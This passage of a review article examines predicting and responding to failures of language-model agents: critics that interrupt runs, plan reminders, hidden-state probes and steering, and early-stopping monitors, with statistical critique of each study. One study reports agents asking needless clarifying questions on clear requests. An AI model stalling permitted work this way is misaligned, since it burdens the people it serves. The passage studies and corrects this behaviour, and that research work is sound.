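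| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotpotQA and GAIA, even the best variant never did better than leaving the agent alone, and it lowered MiniMax's score by more than 25 points on each. Critics with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one.

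Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a simple formula. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic, r the share of those failures that become successes with it, and d the share of successes that become failures. Then

change in success = p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. The threshold is therefore 0.56/0.68, or 82%, and the formula gives a gain of between four and five points. An agent that failed half its tasks would lose 22 points at the same rates.

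The formula also shows why better prediction helps little. A perfect critic would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, so d would be zero and the gain would be p · r. If the agent fails 40% of its tasks and the interruption rescues 12% of those, the gain is 4.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that perfect prediction would add only 4 to 8 points.

But r and d also include chance differences between runs. If every task had a 50% chance of success regardless of the critic, half of the failures would become successes in a second set of runs, and half of the successes would become failures. Much of the 56% could be due to chance, and 50 tasks with an 11% success rate provide few successes from which to estimate it. A second set of runs without the critic would show how many outcomes change anyway. MiniMax's losses are stronger evidence because they are differences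 in overall success.

The evidence for an improvement on ALFWorld is weaker. Qwen's gain of 2.8 points has a p-value of 0.014, but it comes from the best of four variants, and a simple correction for testing four would raise the p-value to 0.056. The pilot results had also favoured rollback, but append did best in the full test.

### When a correct warning has no useful response

A run can fail because the task is too hard, because the model is too weak, or because that particular attempt went badly. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, point out that each cause calls for a different response. The operator might stop or ask a person for help if the task is too hard, or switch to a stronger model if the current one is too weak. Retrying with the same model makes sense mainly after a bad attempt.

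An invented example shows how an alarm can predict failures well but miss the ones that a retry would probably fix. An agent solves easy tasks 90% of the time and hard tasks 10% of the time, with equal numbers of each. An alarm that goes off for every hard task and no easy task has an AUROC of 0.90 and catches 90% of the failures, but retrying one of those failures works only 10% of the time. The failures it misses are on easy tasks, where a retry would work 90% of the time, so the operator would do better to retry those.

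Real coding agents could benefit from retries. In repeated runs of two Llama models on 522 software issues, Shi and Assunção attribute 53% of the variation in outcomes to the difficulty of the issue and 42% to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. Their failure predictors, trained on runs of newer models, mostly picked up difficulty, since 64% to 82% of the variance in their scores was between issues. This fits a result they cite from Fail-Fast, a system that restarts a coding agent when it predicts failure. Its restarts from scratch raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

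Reminding an agent of its plan after a warning makes sense if the agent has lost track of a good plan. Rereading the plan would not have helped the agent that planned to find a clean knife, took an unwashed one and then got stuck, because the plan didn't include washing the knife.

### Reminding the agent of its plan

Programs that run agents on long tasks often delete or summarise old messages because a model can process only a limited amount of text. Mehta and Datta tested using their probe to restore the plan when the agent needed it in this situation. Llama-3.1-70B attempted each of 30 ALFWorld tasks five times under each of four policies, with at most 20 steps per run.

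| What the model could see | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| Standing instructions and the last four messages | 33 of 150 | 22.0% |
| The same, with the plan always included | 31 of 150 | 20.7% |
| The same, with the plan added when the probe fired | 37 of 150 | 24.7% |

The probe triggered a reminder when its estimate of the plan signal fell below 0.15, for an average of 6.1 reminders per run. The first version of the study used the drop from 56.7% to 22.0% as part of the evidence for its claim that plans do not persist.

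The test can't isolate the plan's effect, because shortening the history removed much more than the plan. Four messages hold roughly two actions and their results. An agent looking for a knife in 25 places would soon lose its record of which ones it had checked, and the plan does not contain that record. Mehta and Datta also think the loss of recent observations and actions explains why the plan did not help. To measure that effect, they would have to delete only the plan exchange.

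The third policy kept the plan in view at every step and did not raise success, so better-timed reminders from any probe probably would not have helped much here.

The probe was also used on shortened histories, although it had been trained on full histories that contained the plan. Once the plan has dropped out of the shortened history, there is no plan to remove, so the true plan signal is zero and an accurate probe should fire at every step until the plan returns. Most runs failed, and if the failed runs used all 20 steps, the average run had at least a dozen steps after the plan dropped out, about twice the number of reminders. The probe therefore seems to have missed many steps where it should have fired.

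#### What the revision withdrew

The revised version gives the counts but no standard errors, confidence intervals or p-values, because Mehta and Datta no longer have the table of per-task results. The first version reported p < 0.001 for the drop from full to shortened history. It also reported p = 0.89 for keeping the plan and p = 0.67 for the probe's reminders, each compared with the shortened history alone.

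The old standard errors looked too small. All four match √(s(1 − s)/150), where s is the success rate. This formula treats the 150 runs as independent, but they were five runs on each of 30 tasks, and runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes.

The drop of 34.7 points is almost three times its standard error even under the pessimistic assumption that all five runs of a task always end the same way. That assumption leaves only 30 independent results per policy and gives a standard error of about 12 points. The difference of 2.7 points between the probe's reminders and no reminders is smaller than its standard error, which would be about 5 points even if all 150 runs per policy were independent. The reminders could therefore have helped by ten points or done some harm.

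#### Reminders in longer runs

Mehta and Datta also tested reminders on 30 tasks, in runs of up to 200 steps. They compared an agent left alone, one that received a reminder when the predicted signal fell below 0.10, and one that always renewed its plan. The number of tasks solved differed by at most one among the three.

In one run, the agent had to heat an object and put it somewhere. At step 5 the predicted signal was 0.041, so the program intervened with a reminder, and the agent finished the task at step 7. The comparison group suggests that the agent would probably have finished anyway. Without that group, the run would look like a success for early warning.

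### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

An operator could also skip the reminder and push the hidden state itself in some direction, as Kaur and colleagues did in ScienceWorld. This is called *steering*, and it replaces the state h with

h′ = h + αu,

where u is a direction associated with the plan signal and α sets the size of the push. If the model uses that direction to follow its plan, a push along it should change what the agent does.

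Mehta and Datta tried this at layer 32, on 30 tasks with five pairs of runs each. At α = 0.5, success rose from 54.7% to 56.0%, a gain of 1.33 points (95% confidence interval −8.0 to +11.3). The first three sets of runs showed a gain of 8.9 points and the next two showed a loss of 10.0, so stopping early would have given a misleadingly good result. At α = 1 and α = 2, success was 3.3 points below the baseline. A more selective method that adjusted the contributions of individual attention heads raised success by 3.3 points at one strength and lowered it by 4.4 at twice that strength.

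The interval is wide enough to include a useful effect, so this result does not prove that the direction is irrelevant. The push may have been the wrong size, or strengthening the plan's influence may not help an agent find a knife. But the experiment provides no evidence that the direction affects whether the agent succeeds.

As the Llama rhyming results showed, a probe can read something the model hardly uses. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, but the later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second will predict the model's behaviour as well as one that reads the first, but changing the second number won't change that behaviour.

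#### A probe that passed a causal test

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, ran a much clearer test on a much simpler problem. Their agent sees three items and a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and must either act on an item or ask a question. Some models ask which draft the user means even when only one fits. The researchers labelled these needless questions with a fixed rule that imitates a human supervisor, and later checked the rule against human judgements.

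Linear probes trained on the last prompt token predicted whether the model would ask or act, with an AUROC of about 1.0 in all five model families studied. On Qwen2.5-3B, a baseline that used only the prompt's text, including its words, the position of the right item and the number of similar items, reached 0.93 to 0.99. The model always chose its most probable output, so the prompt fully determined its behaviour. A near-perfect score was therefore weak evidence of what was happening inside the model.

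Two other checks tested the procedure for errors. In the first, probes trained on permuted labels had to score at chance, averaged over five permutations. The second used a probe for whether a request was ambiguous. The researchers had written the requests in pairs with identical instructions, and only the list of items after the instruction made one of them ambiguous. The hidden states of each pair were therefore identical at the last token of the instruction, so any success in telling them apart there would have revealed a bug. Neither check can replace the text-only baseline, because a probe that uses only superficial features of the prompt can pass both.

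The causal test changed only the state's position along the probe's direction. If d is that direction, scaled to length one, and t is the target value, the edited state is

h′ = h + (t − d · h)d.

For example, with h = (3, 1), d = (1, 0) and t = −2, the new state is (−2, 1). When the target was well beyond the average for cases in which the model acted, the edit turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. On Qwen the rate was 97%, and the model acted on the correct one of three items in 95% of cases, which a random disruption would be unlikely to produce.

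The comparison with random directions provides only limited evidence. Zavattari and colleagues ran it only with a milder edit, which moved the state to the average for acting cases. On Qwen, this edit changed 15 of 74 decisions along the probe's direction and none along a random one. But random directions barely separate acting cases from the others, so the random edit hardly moved the state. They also tried a direction that separated prompts saying "always ask" from prompts saying "never ask". It changed only 5 of 74 decisions on Qwen. On gemma-2-2b it changed all 76, while the probe's direction changed 9, so the probe's direction was not the best one for changing that model's behaviour.

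The ambiguity probe was also highly accurate, but it failed the causal test. Pushing the state strongly towards "unambiguous" removed at most one of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on gemma. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" when the model was about to act caused almost no new questions, although this part had only 25 cases. The models seemed to encode that the request was clear but still produced needless questions.

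#### Steering when two probes disagree

The next experiment combined the two probes. When one indicated that the request was clear and the other that Qwen was about to ask a question, the program edited the model's state at that one token. In three sets of 200 new requests, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions did not help, and the simulated supervisor had to step in slightly more often.

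With steering, the agent acted without asking on two to four more ambiguous requests in each set, and a wrong action can do more damage than a needless question. Still, the result is good evidence that acting on a probe can help. The steering worked on a single decision with a known remedy, applied at the moment of the decision, and none of these conditions holds when a plan fades.

Another failure in the same study was fixed without probes or steering. In 45% to 67% of runs, agents asked a question, received an answer and asked again. The program had not been showing them their own first question. Once it showed them that question, they stopped repeating it on both models tested. Repairing the program around a model may likewise be the right response to some warnings about the model's behaviour.

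### Stopping runs early

Stopping a doomed run doesn't require the agent to do anything, and the probe's direction doesn't have to play a causal role. But stopping can't rescue a run. In the formula above, r is zero, so success can only fall, and the benefit has to come from the saved computation.

*Doomed from the Start*, by Kai Ruan and colleagues, tests whether acting on the warning helps, using a cascade of linear probes. After each of the first six rounds of a run, a probe estimates the risk of failure from the hidden state at the end of the agent's latest action, and the program stops the run if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The operator chooses a *recall* target, the share of eventually successful runs that must survive all six checks.

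The thresholds have to be set together because errors can add up across checks. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues tried 46,656 combinations of recall limits for the six rounds and kept the one that saved the most on a validation set while meeting the overall target with a small margin.

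The agents used three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and worked in TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. At a recall target of 90%, the cascade saved 24.7% to 60.2% of generated tokens, depending on the model and environment, but lost about one in ten successful runs. At 95%, it saved 13.6% to 45.0% and lost about one in twenty. In ALFWorld with Qwen-2.5-7B, it saved only 10.7% at the 95% target.

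Probes on hidden states had the clearest advantage over observable behaviour in WebShop with the smallest model. At the 95% target, the probes saved 41.6% of tokens, while a predictor that used features such as the number of tokens, the model's confidence in them and error messages saved 9.9%.

A strict guarantee on recall requires many successful runs. With n successful runs in a separate test sample, the highest recall anyone can certify with 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n), even if the cascade stops none of them. With 114 successful runs, the limit is about 97.4%, and certifying 99% requires 299 runs.

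Ruan and colleagues used recorded runs to calculate the token savings. They did not measure time or money, or test whether using the saved tokens for new attempts would solve more tasks.

#### The same idea under a fixed budget

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* addresses that last point by counting how many different software tasks each policy solved within a fixed number of tokens. At each turn, a policy chose a task and drew one of that task's ten recorded runs at random. The tokens used in that run counted against the policy's limit.

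The strongest policies chose tasks by their estimated chance of success per token. One of them started with success rates from another model and updated them after every attempt. Another policy worked through all the tasks and used a monitor to stop runs that looked bad after five turns. It solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer of the 250 tasks, depending on the budget. With the same monitor added, the task-choosing policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than without it, but every confidence interval included zero.

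The monitor here was Automata, which reads observable behaviour, so this was not a direct test of hidden-state probes. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of different quality to find out how good any monitor would have to be. Stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On another data set, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, perhaps because a policy with such a small budget sticks to easy tasks, where few runs need stopping.

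The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they measured different things.

| | *Doomed from the Start* | EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | Small models, 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Laguna-XS.2, a stronger coding model |
| Tasks | Crafting and shopping, at most 20 rounds | Real software bugs, typically 40 to 55 steps |
| Signal | Mainly hidden states | Observable behaviour, plus simulated monitors |
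| Measure | Tokens saved at a chosen recall | Tasks solved with a fixed number of tokens |
| Compared against | Never stopping, or stopping at only one round | Choosing tasks by expected success per token |

The difference in models matters because weaker models' failures are easier to predict, but the comparison policy probably matters even more. Suppose an agent always fails one task and always solves another. A probe that only recognises the first task can stop every attempt at it after one round, saving many tokens without losing any successes. The probe would compare well with a policy that never stops a run, but an operator who already knew the success rates would not have started those runs.

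The savings in *Doomed from the Start* could be largely of this kind. Ruan and colleagues could check this by computing their probes' within-task AUROC on their existing data, which contain eight runs of each TextCraft task and four of each WebShop task. Even a probe that detects only task difficulty could be useful for new tasks with no record of past attempts. The fixed-budget comparison doesn't cover that situation well, because its task-choosing policies were given the average number of tokens used on each task in advance.
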